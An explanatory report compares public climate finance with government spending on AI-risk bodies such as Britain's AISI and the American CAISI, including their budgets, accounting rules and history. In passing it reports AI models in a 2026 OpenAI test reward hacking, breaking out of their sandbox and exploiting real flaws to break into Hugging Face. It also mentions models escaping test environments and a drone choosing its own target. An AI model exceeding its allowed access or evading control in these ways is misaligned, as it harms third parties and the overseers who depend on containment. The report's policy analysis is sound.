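# Public spending on climate change and government effort on AI risk compared

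## How climate change and AI risk reached governments

Climate change is the warming of the planet by greenhouse gases, mainly carbon dioxide from burning coal, oil and gas. AI risk is the chance of large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. Governments recognise both as dangers that cross borders, but several hundred billion dollars of public money goes into climate change each year, while the public bodies that study and reduce AI risk have annual budgets of tens of millions each. Governments have also worked on climate change for far longer, which affects almost any comparison between the two.

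### The two problems

A coal power station earns money from its electricity, but its carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and contributes to heat waves, droughts and higher seas. These mostly harm people who never bought the electricity. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than those who cause it. Similarly, a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to wait for the others. This is why so much climate policy runs through treaties. Most governments work on both mitigation (reducing emissions) and adaptation (reducing the harm from warming).

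AI risk is harder to picture, because the term covers events that have little in common apart from the technology. Misuse means that people do harm with a system that works as designed. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* cites a disclosure by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, that Iran used the company's AI to attack American ships. An accident is harm that nobody intends. In *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), by the New York Times reporter Chico Harlan, Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes a slow accident in which people automate one process after another until the whole system runs itself, and then something breaks. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues an aim its operators did not choose, and they cannot stop or correct it. In the extreme case, which is behind talk of human extinction, the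 system also improves itself until it is far more capable than the people who built it.

These categories overlap in practice. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model has to exploit software flaws that testers have planted inside a sealed-off virtual machine. According to Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, OpenAI had trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many of their safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. When the tasks seemed impossible, the models found real flaws in software outside the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Journalists described the agents as going "rogue". Hattiangadi and colleagues prefer the term reward hacking, which means performing a task in a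 way the designers did not intend, and hold OpenAI fully responsible. A government trying to prevent a repeat would probably adopt much the same testing rules whichever description it accepted.

AI risk involves an externality too. Khomyn, in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, argues that each AI company captures the rewards of moving fast but bears only a fraction of the damage from a disaster, so without compulsory standards a company loses money by investing in safety. A coal plant is in much the same position. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a blog essay generally friendly to the analogy, lists several differences. AI risk has no agreed measure, as global warming does. Success in AI safety often means another year without a catastrophe, which is harder to present as progress in a budget speech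 than a new wind farm.

### Climate change since 1988

Scientists had begun to see warming as a possible problem by the 1950s, and the first World Climate Conference met in 1979. The official process began in 1988, when two UN agencies, the UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the science for policymakers. That December, the UN General Assembly resolution *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988) endorsed the panel, urged governments to treat climate change as a priority, and asked the panel to suggest elements for a possible climate treaty.

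The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first report in 1990. That year, according to the IPCC's *Timeline* (2023), the UN General Assembly noted the findings and decided to open negotiations. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, which gave them a shared aim and a regular conference but no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for rich countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 drew pledges from nearly every country, with the aim of holding warming well below 2°C and if possible to 1.5°C. In its own history, the IPCC credits its first report with a decisive role in the convention and links later reports to Kyoto and Paris. The order of events fits this account, but the IPCC may overstate its own influence.

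Harlan reports that current policies point to about 2.6°C of warming, down from about 4°C in earlier projections but still well above what governments have said they would accept. Much of the money came late. The Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, passed in 2022, 34 years after the IPCC was founded. Second Thoughts puts estimates of its cost at between hundreds of billions of dollars and a trillion or more. Congress cut back many of the law's tax credits in 2025. According to Second Thoughts, the law depended on decades of work by campaigners and policy organisations, and on technology that was not available at a usable price when the problem first came up, such as solar panels, which cost roughly 400 times as much in 1975 as they do now.

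### AI risk since 2023

Warnings about AI also circulated for years before governments took them up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case for worrying about AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The G7 group of rich democracies touched on AI at its 2021 and 2022 summits, but the subject was not central at either, according to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. That changed within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the spring of 2023, more than 1,100 technology figures signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in developing advanced AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

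In November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and attributes the danger to "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control". The signatories accepted that the harm could be catastrophic and resolved to keep meeting, but they took on no binding duties and pledged no money.

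The more lasting result of that autumn was a new kind of public body, the AI safety institute. Around the time of the summit, Britain launched what a government statement to the UK Parliament called the world's first AI Safety Institute, to test models and do research, and the United States announced its own the same week. The British body is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), while the American one became CAISI in June 2025 and CAISSI in autumn 2026. Summits in South Korea and France followed Bletchley, but according to Lawfare, by 2024 the G7 was considering AI's benefits as well as its risks.

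In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing development. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic with a post on X saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post reached more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares it with a very similar resignation post by Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views.

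Politicians responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause development. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all backed a slower pace, but President Trump rejected it, saying it might give China the lead. Even so, the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns on the issue, ran headlines in its *AI Safety Newsletter* that autumn about the start of a US–China dialogue on AI, a White House accord with six AI companies, and midterm elections that favoured candidates who back AI regulation. Legislation was slower. The House of Representatives went into a seven-week recess that September, and according to Understanding AI, any AI bill was unlikely to pass before the new year.

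The IPCC was founded in 1988, 35 years before the Bletchley summit on AI and 37 years before the United Nations created a scientific panel for AI. There was no climate convention three years after the IPCC's founding, and there is no global treaty on frontier AI three years after Bletchley, so AI risk now stands roughly where climate change stood in 1991. Kyoto came nine years after the IPCC's founding, and Paris came 27 years after it. Agencies, programmes and budget lines take time to build, so some of the present gap in money would probably exist even if every government thought AI the worse danger. Whether that excuses the gap depends on how fast the harm arrives. Taking 27 years to reach the Paris agreement was slow even for a problem that builds up over decades, and Second Thoughts expects AI to move faster than the climate does, possibly much faster.

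### The complaint

Critics complain that governments spend thousands of times more on climate change than on AI risk, even though some experts consider AI the greater danger. If governments spend a few hundred billion dollars on climate change and a hundred million on AI risk, the ratio is several thousand to one, but the exact figure varies considerably depending on what one counts.

Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, comes closest to the standard wording, describing two civilisation-scale risks of which the world takes only one seriously. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, told Harlan that AI is the bigger existential risk. Bill Gates argued in 2025 that climate change would not wipe people out. A year later he said governments were "way behind" on AI, according to Interaksyon's *Governments worldwide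 are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates* (2026), though the dangers he named were lost jobs, attacks and addiction to AI companions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year on catastrophic AI risk could be justified under some assumptions. The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026) criticises the press for giving only a few paragraphs to a drone that had picked its own target and killed three civilians in Ukraine, while running 156 articles about hosepipe bans over the same weekend, by the writer's unscientific count.

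Few of these people want less done about the climate. Chatonsky describes the climate effort as enormous by comparison and still not enough. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reports a 2023 interview in which Hinton said that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, while taking care not to devalue climate change. Instead of using climate spending as his benchmark, Hinton wanted safety to get resources comparable to those that go into developing AI.

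Others reject the premise. Hattiangadi and colleagues argue that any rational estimate of AI doom is minuscule because nobody has a roadmap to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in every area of ability). They hold that climate change is the existential risk, and that the data centres behind AI make it worse. The weak step in their argument is inferring a minuscule risk from the lack of a roadmap, since not knowing how to build something is also a reason to be unsure how far off it is. Leah Stokes, who teaches environmental policy at the University of California, Santa Barbara, objects that climate change is killing people now, while the AI threat is hypothetical. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the press for taking AI insiders' forecasts on trust. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two veterans of arguments over environmental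 catastrophe, is sceptical of doom estimates for AI but accepts that governments have real AI risks to deal with.

Mukunda, in *Americans are better preppers than their government*, makes the opposite complaint, that the United States says it can't afford climate protection while it puts about 3% of GDP into building AI. That figure doesn't contradict the first complaint, because a country can invest heavily in building AI while spending almost nothing on AI risk.

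### Three explanations

One possible explanation for such uneven government spending is perceived severity, meaning how likely and how bad people, experts or governments judge a harm to be. If officials agree with Stokes rather than Ord, that would be enough to explain small AI budgets.

Another is tractability, meaning how much of a problem a given increase in resources would solve. In 2023, Hinton said that the remedy for climate change was plain ("just stop burning carbon"), but that for AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". A finance ministry that can buy solar panels to cut emissions may not know what to buy to prevent loss of control of AI.

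The last is salience, or how prominent an issue is in people's minds when they vote or set priorities. Salience can change even when the evidence doesn't. Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth safety-minded departure or mass statement from the leading AI companies since 2023. Lichtenberg attributes its reach partly to public anger about data centres and partly to what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 170 million views are little evidence of whether Coxon was right, though they may be better evidence of what a legislature will fund.

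## What counts as public spending on climate change

Public money for climate change comes mostly as loans and investments, with only a small part coming directly from government budgets. The fullest count comes from the Climate Policy Initiative, a research and advisory organisation that has published one every year since 2011. It defines climate finance as any public or private money that goes into mitigation or adaptation, and public climate finance as the part that comes from governments, public banks, climate funds and state-owned firms. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at $2.008 trillion in 2024 and the public part at about $763 billion.

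### How the count works

Countries have never agreed on a definition of climate finance. Joe Thwaites of the American environmental group NRDC, quoted in Carbon Brief's *COP29*, explains that rich countries oppose any definition that would limit it to certain financial instruments, while oil states oppose any that would exclude fossil fuel projects. The Climate Policy Initiative follows a UN committee's working definition and adds its own accounting rules, set out in the tracking methodology for its *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025). The 2026 edition follows the same approach.

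The count consists of firm commitments of new money to real projects. When a bank closes the financing contract for a wind farm, the whole sum goes into that year's total, even if the bank pays it out over several years. Some of the money is never paid out, because sponsors cancel or shrink their projects. The Climate Policy Initiative accepts that actual payments would be a more accurate measure, but too few institutions report them consistently.

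The total excludes a pension fund's purchase of an existing solar farm, because the sale builds nothing new. It excludes guarantees and insurance because a public bank that promises to cover a lender's losses may never have to pay. It also excludes nuclear power and all spending on fossil fuels, including spending that would lower emissions, such as making a coal plant more efficient.

The organisation draws on more than 30 data sources, so the same solar farm can appear in a development bank's survey, a commercial database and a register of green bonds. Analysts look for these overlaps and keep the most detailed record. They also record money only where it goes into a project, so they count a loan from the World Bank but not a government's earlier payment into the bank. They exclude the cost of a solar panel factory because the price of the panels already covers it, and they exclude research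 spending for the same reason. They also leave out feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a renewable generator a set price for its electricity and so repay the cost of building.

This is sound accounting for a total, but it leaves out much of what governments do. A feed-in tariff may support a wind farm for years, but the count will include only the investment by the company that built it. Public support under the Inflation Reduction Act is probably undercounted in a similar way, since the act relied heavily on tax credits. When an American investor puts money into a solar farm in exchange for tax benefits, the Climate Policy Initiative records that money as part of the project's capital, but does not seem to count the revenue the Treasury gives up as public spending.

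### Who supplies the $2 trillion

Abraham and colleagues divide the 2024 total by the kind of institution that supplied the money:

| Source | 2024, $ billion |
|---|---|
| Commercial banks and other private lenders | 572 |
| Households | 333 |
| Private companies | 327 |
| State-owned financial institutions | 172 |
| State-owned firms | 157 |
| Governments' own budgets | 140 |
| National development banks | 126 |
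| Multilateral development banks | 120 |
| Development banks that one country owns and that lend abroad | 34 |
| Multilateral climate funds | 3 |
| Other, public and private | 24 |

Private sources supply more than $1.2 trillion. Households supply more than twice as much as government budgets, mostly by buying electric cars ($111 billion) and small solar systems ($87 billion). The public rows add up to about $750 billion, or $763 billion with smaller sources such as export credit agencies. Government budgets make up less than a fifth of that public total. The multilateral climate funds, which get much attention at climate summits, supply 0.2% of all climate finance.

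Most public money comes as loans. Abraham and colleagues estimate that loans on ordinary commercial terms have made up over 60% of public flows since 2019, though many borrowers could not have got terms as good on their own. In their 2024 breakdown, they classify a smaller amount, $296 billion, as non-concessional public debt, perhaps because they put borrowing by state-owned firms under another heading. Loans at below-market rates came to $51 billion. Grants from all sources came to $134 billion, about 7% of all climate finance.

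The figures for budgets and grants are among the least certain in the report. Abraham and colleagues list domestic government spending among the flows they capture poorly, which suggests that $140 billion is too low. Some of the estimates may instead be too high, because the methodology counts all spending on public charging points for electric cars as government grants. The 2026 edition puts grants in 2023 at $122 billion and household spending at $335 billion, whereas a year earlier the Climate Policy Initiative had put them at $57 billion and $470 billion. The total for 2023 changed only from $1.903 trillion to $1.891 trillion, so it is much more certain than the split between grants, loans and purchases. This uncertainty about the split affects any comparison with AI risk, because the public bodies that work on AI risk are funded from budgets, and grants and budget lines are the nearest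 equivalent in climate spending.

### Hard cases

Suppose a family buys a battery electric car for $40,000 when a similar petrol car costs $35,000. The Climate Policy Initiative counts the full price. It attributes any borrowed part to commercial lenders and adjusts the family's share for any government subsidy. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that also tracks energy investment, would count only the extra $5,000. The full price shows how much money goes into clean transport, while the extra cost is closer to what the family pays for the sake of the climate. The Climate Policy Initiative is inconsistent here, because it counts only the extra cost of a new efficient appliance. For transport as a whole, its method gives $492 billion in 2024, compared with the IEA's $312 billion.

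The two organisations' totals are nevertheless very close, largely by coincidence. Without fossil fuels, the IEA's figure for 2024 is $2.031 trillion, about 1% above the Climate Policy Initiative's. The IEA includes $388 billion for electricity grids, while the Climate Policy Initiative counts only lines that serve renewable plants exclusively, worth about $1 billion. The IEA also includes $72 billion for nuclear and other clean power but leaves out adaptation. Abraham and colleagues have provisional estimates for grids, metro systems and household adaptation that would raise their own total to about $2.25 trillion.

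The Climate Policy Initiative treats a firm as public if a government owns most of it, so a solar farm built by a Chinese state firm counts as public climate finance, while an identical farm built by a private company counts as private. The rule has some merit, since the Chinese state directs credit towards clean energy and sets the industrial policy that these firms follow. But the firm sells its electricity and expects a return, and no finance ministry had to choose between the solar farm and other public spending, such as a hospital. China accounts for 72% of the money from state-owned firms and state-owned financial institutions. If that share holds for 2024, it comes to about $237 billion, and excluding it would reduce the public total from $763 billion to roughly $526 billion.

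A loan repaid with interest counts in full, and later repayments are not subtracted. Climate Policy Initiative's *The Methodology behind the Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025) gives the example of a $60 million loan from the Export-Import Bank of Korea for sewers in the Cambodian town of Ta Khmau. Korea lent the money on easy terms, so part of it is in effect a gift. Economists call that part the grant element, and it must be at least 25% for a loan to qualify as official aid under OECD rules. At that minimum, the gift would be worth $15 million. A loan at market rates contains no gift, although the public lender still takes the risk that the borrower won't repay. It is also slightly odd to count the sewers as climate spending, because the project's stated purpose is better hygiene through less pollution. Climate Policy Initiative does not check every lender's decision to label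 a project as climate finance.

A carbon tax raises revenue, so it does not count as public climate finance, although a railway built with that revenue can. The tax can still change what a whole economy builds, and Abraham and colleagues include European carbon pricing among the policies that have accompanied large-scale private investment. A government that relied entirely on a carbon tax and strict building standards might cut emissions quickly while supplying almost no climate finance. Public spending is therefore a poor measure of how seriously a government takes climate change. The same caution applies to AI, where a testing requirement may cost the state very little.

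The Climate Policy Initiative does not subtract fossil fuel subsidies from its total for public climate finance, although they work against climate policy. Abraham and colleagues note that these subsidies exceeded $1 trillion in 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised fuel prices. Public climate finance that year was about $719 billion, so by a crude comparison governments and public institutions spent more on making fossil fuels cheaper than on dealing with climate change. This comparison exaggerates, because 2022 was an unusual year and many of the loans and investments counted as climate finance were never subsidies. Still, the usual figures for public climate finance are gross, and the net figure may be below zero in some years.

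### The OECD's smaller figure

Climate negotiators more often use a much smaller number, the climate finance that developed countries provided or mobilised for developing countries. OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts it at $136.7 billion in 2024, up from $132.8 billion in 2023. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, tracks this number against the developed countries' 2009 promise to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020, an amount they first reached in 2022.

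The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013‑2024* divides the figure into four parts: finance from rich countries' own aid agencies and development banks, their share of what multilateral banks and climate funds provide, export credits, and the private investment that public money brings in. Only a share of the multilateral banks' finance counts because developing countries also own part of these banks. Rich countries account for 71.6% of the Asian Development Bank, for example, so $71.6 million of a $100 million loan counts towards the promise. Across all the multilateral development banks, the OECD attributes $50.5 billion of the $71.3 billion provided to rich countries' contributions. Private investment makes up $30.5 billion of the total, which leaves $106.2 billion of public money.

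The OECD leaves out what developing countries spend on themselves. Abraham and colleagues find that $1.16 trillion of climate finance went to emerging and developing economies in 2024, 85% of it from domestic sources and the largest part of it in China. The OECD also omits finance between developing countries. But it includes guarantees and insurance for exports, which the Climate Policy Initiative excludes, so the OECD's smaller figure is not just a part of the Initiative's larger one. The closest match in the Initiative's data is the $198 billion of public money that crossed a border in 2024, regardless of how rich the sending and receiving countries were.

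Developing countries and campaigners have long disputed the OECD's numbers. When the OECD published a special report in 2015 to reassure countries about progress, India's finance ministry answered with an estimate 26 times smaller. According to Carbon Brief, the ministry counted only money that climate funds had already paid out and that it considered "new and additional". 350.org's *New OECD figures show climate finance reaching $136.7bn in 2024* (2026) calls the latest progress "overstated, too slow, and increasingly unjust". Part of the complaint is about loans, which Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* reports still dominate the public part of the total. Low-income countries received 7% of the money. The objection to counting loans at face value is stronger for these figures than for the global total, because rich countries presented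 the $100 billion as help, and a loan at market rates is limited help to a country already in debt.

### Slower growth and recent cuts

Global climate finance has doubled since 2019, but its growth has slowed every year since 2021. It rose by 30% that year, then by 22%, 16% and, in 2024, 6%. For 2025, Abraham and colleagues estimate about $2.06 trillion, a rise of about 2.5%. This estimate is uncertain because only five of their 22 datasets were complete for the year and they had to project most of the rest. Cheaper equipment accounts for some of the slowdown, since a dollar now buys more solar panels. Private money has also grown faster than public money. The two were roughly equal in 2019 and 2020, but the private share was 62% in 2023 and 2024.

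International public climate finance is shrinking. It fell by 6% in 2024, before the largest aid cuts, and the public part of the OECD's climate finance figure fell that year for the first time on record. Official aid for all purposes then dropped by 23% in 2025 to $174 billion, the steepest fall on record. NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) attributes 70% of that fall to the United States. In 2025 the United States also cancelled its outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund, the largest UN climate fund. Britain halved its £1.6 billion pledge to the fund in May 2026, although it had signed agreements to pay and the fund had budgeted for the money. A month later, under pressure from the Trump administration, the World Bank dropped its target of putting 45% of its financing into projects with climate benefits.

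The World Bank kept separate climate targets for its main lending arms after more than 100 developing countries wrote in defence of its climate plan. Climate finance from the multilateral development banks for low- and middle-income countries rose by 21% in 2025 to a record $103 billion, and the UN climate funds approved a record $3.9 billion. NRDC counts only seven countries that have announced new multi-year pledges since 2024, but all seven promised more than before.

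These cuts hurt the poorest countries but have less effect on the global total. International public finance for the least developed countries fell by 24% in 2024, and they have few other sources. But only about a quarter of public climate finance goes to other countries, so the global total depends much more on what large economies spend at home. Policy reversals in the United States threaten part of the roughly $315 billion that went into climate projects there and in Canada in 2024. In China, investment in large solar farms and onshore wind fell in 2025 amid uncertainty over a reform of electricity pricing, and a one-year drop in Chinese solar investment could easily exceed everything Britain has withdrawn from the Green Climate Fund.

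### Why climate advocates call this too little

Abraham and colleagues estimate that the world needs an average of $7.8 trillion a year for mitigation alone between 2025 and 2030, based on a range of published scenarios that would limit warming to 1.5°C by the end of the century. In 2024, the world put $1.9 trillion into mitigation, about a quarter of that amount. For the early 2030s, even the lowest scenario requires $6.2 trillion a year. Mitigation finance would reach $6.2 trillion in 2033 if it kept growing at its average rate since 2019, about 15% a year. At the 7% growth of 2024, it would take ten years longer.

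The shortfall varies widely by sector. Energy would need about 2.5 times its recent funding, transport about four times, industry 31 times, and farming and forestry 153 times. About 80% of public money for clean energy in 2024 went to wind and solar power, which Abraham and colleagues consider already commercially viable. They want public lenders to leave mature markets to private investors and move into the neglected sectors. On their account, a larger budget with the same priorities would not fix the part of the problem that comes from where the money goes.

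Adaptation received $64 billion in 2024, about 3% of all climate finance, and the $7.8 trillion does not include it. The tracked figure is incomplete, because public lenders usually count only the part of a project that deals with climate risk, and few companies label a flood wall or a cooling system as adaptation. But private investors also have less reason to pay for a sea defence than for a solar farm, because a sea defence produces nothing they can sell. More than 60% of the tracked money comes from international public sources, which are now under pressure.

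The $7.8 trillion covers both private and public investment, and private sources now supply about 65% of mitigation finance. If that share held, public sources would have to provide about $2.7 trillion a year, four times what they put into mitigation in 2024. Not all of the money would be an extra cost, because people would buy cars and build power stations without any climate policy. The estimate also depends on the 1.5°C limit, which current policies are far from meeting. A looser limit would need less investment but bring more damage. Someone who judges by the Paris targets can reasonably call climate change badly underfunded at $2 trillion a year, whatever governments spend on AI.

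## What counts as public spending on AI risk

No organisation tracks public spending on AI risk the way the Climate Policy Initiative tracks climate finance, so any total has to be added up from separate budget documents. The British and American testing bodies, which have the clearest figures, together cost about $90 million a year. A much broader definition that includes a guess for other governments' spending gives about $420 million.

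A workable definition of public spending on AI risk is the money governments spend on public bodies, research and international work meant to reduce that risk. The definition is based on purpose because nobody can yet measure how much a given programme lowers the chance of a disaster. The climate count also relies heavily on stated purposes, but its rules would exclude much of the spending on AI risk because that money goes to salaries, computing time and research rather than physical projects.

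### Britain

DSIT (2025), the British government's science and technology department, set AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, which it describes as enough to maintain current operations. The £60 million is not adjusted for inflation, so at 2% inflation the 2029/30 budget would buy what about £57 million buys in 2026/27. DSIT treats these figures as a guide because it may move money between years and programmes.

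*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (Hürriyet Daily News) converts £120 million to $161 million at the October 2026 exchange rate. At that rate, AISI's £60 million is about $81 million. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (Associated Press) puts CAISSI's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, which fits the £60 million figure.

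HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI without specifying the period it covers, though it specified three years for a smaller grant to an institute that studies AI's economic effects. If the Treasury spreads the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, AISI will have £100 million a year, or about $134 million. If the Treasury provides it all in one year, AISI will have £180 million that year and then return to £60 million.

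Two other resources are easy to overcount. The AI Security Institute advertises more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers, but at least part of that probably comes from its own budget, so adding the two would count some money twice. The institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Other researchers use them too, so only the institute's share of the running costs should count as spending on AI risk, and it gives no figure for that share.

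### The United States

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its allocation was $10 million in each of the three fiscal years up to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the wording Congress agreed for 2026, which gives NIST "no less than" $55 million for AI research and measurement and CAISI "up to" $10 million.

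Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counts the $10 million as part of the $55 million in a letter asking Congress for more funding (ARI 2026). The other $45 million is harder to classify because NIST's AI work includes both a voluntary framework that companies use to manage risks and measurement research that would be useful to industry even if nobody feared a catastrophe.

Some sources give CAISSI a budget of $15 million because they include a loan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, explains that the centre received $10 million, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology. Half of that, added to the annual $10 million, makes $15 million for 2026. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the fund began requiring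 agencies to repay at least half of any new investment in February 2024, and moved towards full repayment in May 2025. If those terms apply to CAISSI's loan, the centre will have to repay part of the extra money from later budgets. The $15 million figure is fair for what the centre could spend in 2026, but $10 million better reflects what Congress gives it each year.

Several proposals would raise that amount. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, reports that the president's budget request for 2027 would raise CAISSI's funding from $11 million to $28 million. IFP puts the request at $27 million. The officials' $11 million starting figure is slightly above the limit Congress set for 2026. NIST as a whole would shrink, since the same request cuts funding for its laboratory programmes from $844 million to $729 million.

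A House bill, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISSI permanently in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported the amendment.

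Obernolte also wrote the draft Great American AI Act with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and they released it in June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill. The draft would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. It covers far more than CAISI and would override some state AI laws, so its passage depends on disputes that have little to do with the centre's budget.

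An authorisation only permits Congress to spend money, and a separate appropriations law must provide it. CAISSI could therefore have a $100 million authorisation and still receive $10 million. Congress has not settled the 2027 budget. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026) reports that the government is funded by a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Such laws usually keep agencies near the previous year's level, which for CAISSI is about $10 million.

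### Other governments and research grants

Figures for other countries are older and less complete. In its 2024 federal budget, Canada promised C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute. Singapore chose a university research centre as its AI safety institute the same year. The centre had started with S$50 million, also for about five years. Each amount is less than US$10 million a year, and either government may have changed its plans since.

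This tally does not include current budgets for the Japanese and South Korean institutes or the EU AI Office. Japan's institute is part of a government agency for information technology, South Korea's is part of a state electronics laboratory, and the EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department. The office enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models but also promotes the use of AI in Europe, so even a complete budget would need to be divided between the two jobs.

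Public research grants are similarly scattered. ARIA, a British agency that funds high-risk research, launched a £59 million programme in 2024 on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. DSIT's plans show only ARIA's total budget, £220 million for 2026/27. In the United States, the National Science Foundation awarded about $11 million in 2023 in the first round of a programme on safe AI systems, and a private foundation provided part of the money. No current worldwide figure for such grants is available. A university project on making software reliable may also reduce AI risk without being labelled as safety research.

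### Private money

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for much of the work on AI safety. Their money is not public spending, but omitting it entirely would make the field look smaller than it is.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has been the largest charitable funder of AI safety for most of the field's history. In a 2023 overview of AI safety funding, the writer Stephen McAleese estimated that it spent about $46 million on the field that year. That was more than four times CAISI's current budget. The estimate is three years old, covers only one funder and depends on which grants count as AI safety, so it is a poor guide to philanthropic spending in 2026.

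Company spending is probably larger but even harder to establish. AI companies generally do not separate safety from their other research costs, and their promises are weak evidence of what they spend. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling systems much smarter than people, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later.

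Private support can also reach public bodies without passing through a budget. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice the £100 million the government is putting in. The credits are worth their face value only if the lab would otherwise have bought that much computing at the normal price, and they cost the companies less than that to provide. The offer is still a large contribution from two firms whose products AISI tests.

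### Hard cases

Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, such as how to make a nerve agent, is the most familiar kind of safety work. It reduces the risk of misuse, and it also makes the model easier to sell, because few businesses want a chatbot that answers such requests. As with the electric car in the climate count, we could count either the full cost or only the extra cost. The extra cost would be the better measure here, but calculating it would require knowing how much of the training the company would have done for commercial reasons alone. The training counts toward the public total only if a government pays for it. AISI's tests of whether such refusals hold up against determined users do count.

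Cyber defence is a more expensive case. The AI security part of HM Treasury's October announcement lists £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to improve the country's defences, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Britain would need some of this protection anyway, because criminals were breaking into computer systems long before language models existed. But AI models can now find and exploit software flaws by themselves, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, so the same defences also limit the damage from misuse or loss of control. They should probably count under a broad definition but not a narrow one.

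The £165 million for biosecurity works much like climate adaptation. The lab will spend its £100 million on using AI to detect biological threats, and another £65 million will strengthen surveillance and help develop treatments for dangerous pathogens. These measures could reduce the number of people harmed by a pathogen designed with an AI system's help, but they do not make the system less able to help design one. They would also help in a natural epidemic. The Treasury does not say how much of the money is meant for AI-related threats alone.

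According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the same Budget provided £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go out of control. This smaller item fits the definition much better. Professional Security also lists £154 million for strengthening cyber defences, but adding that sum could double-count money for the Cyber Shield and the infrastructure centre.

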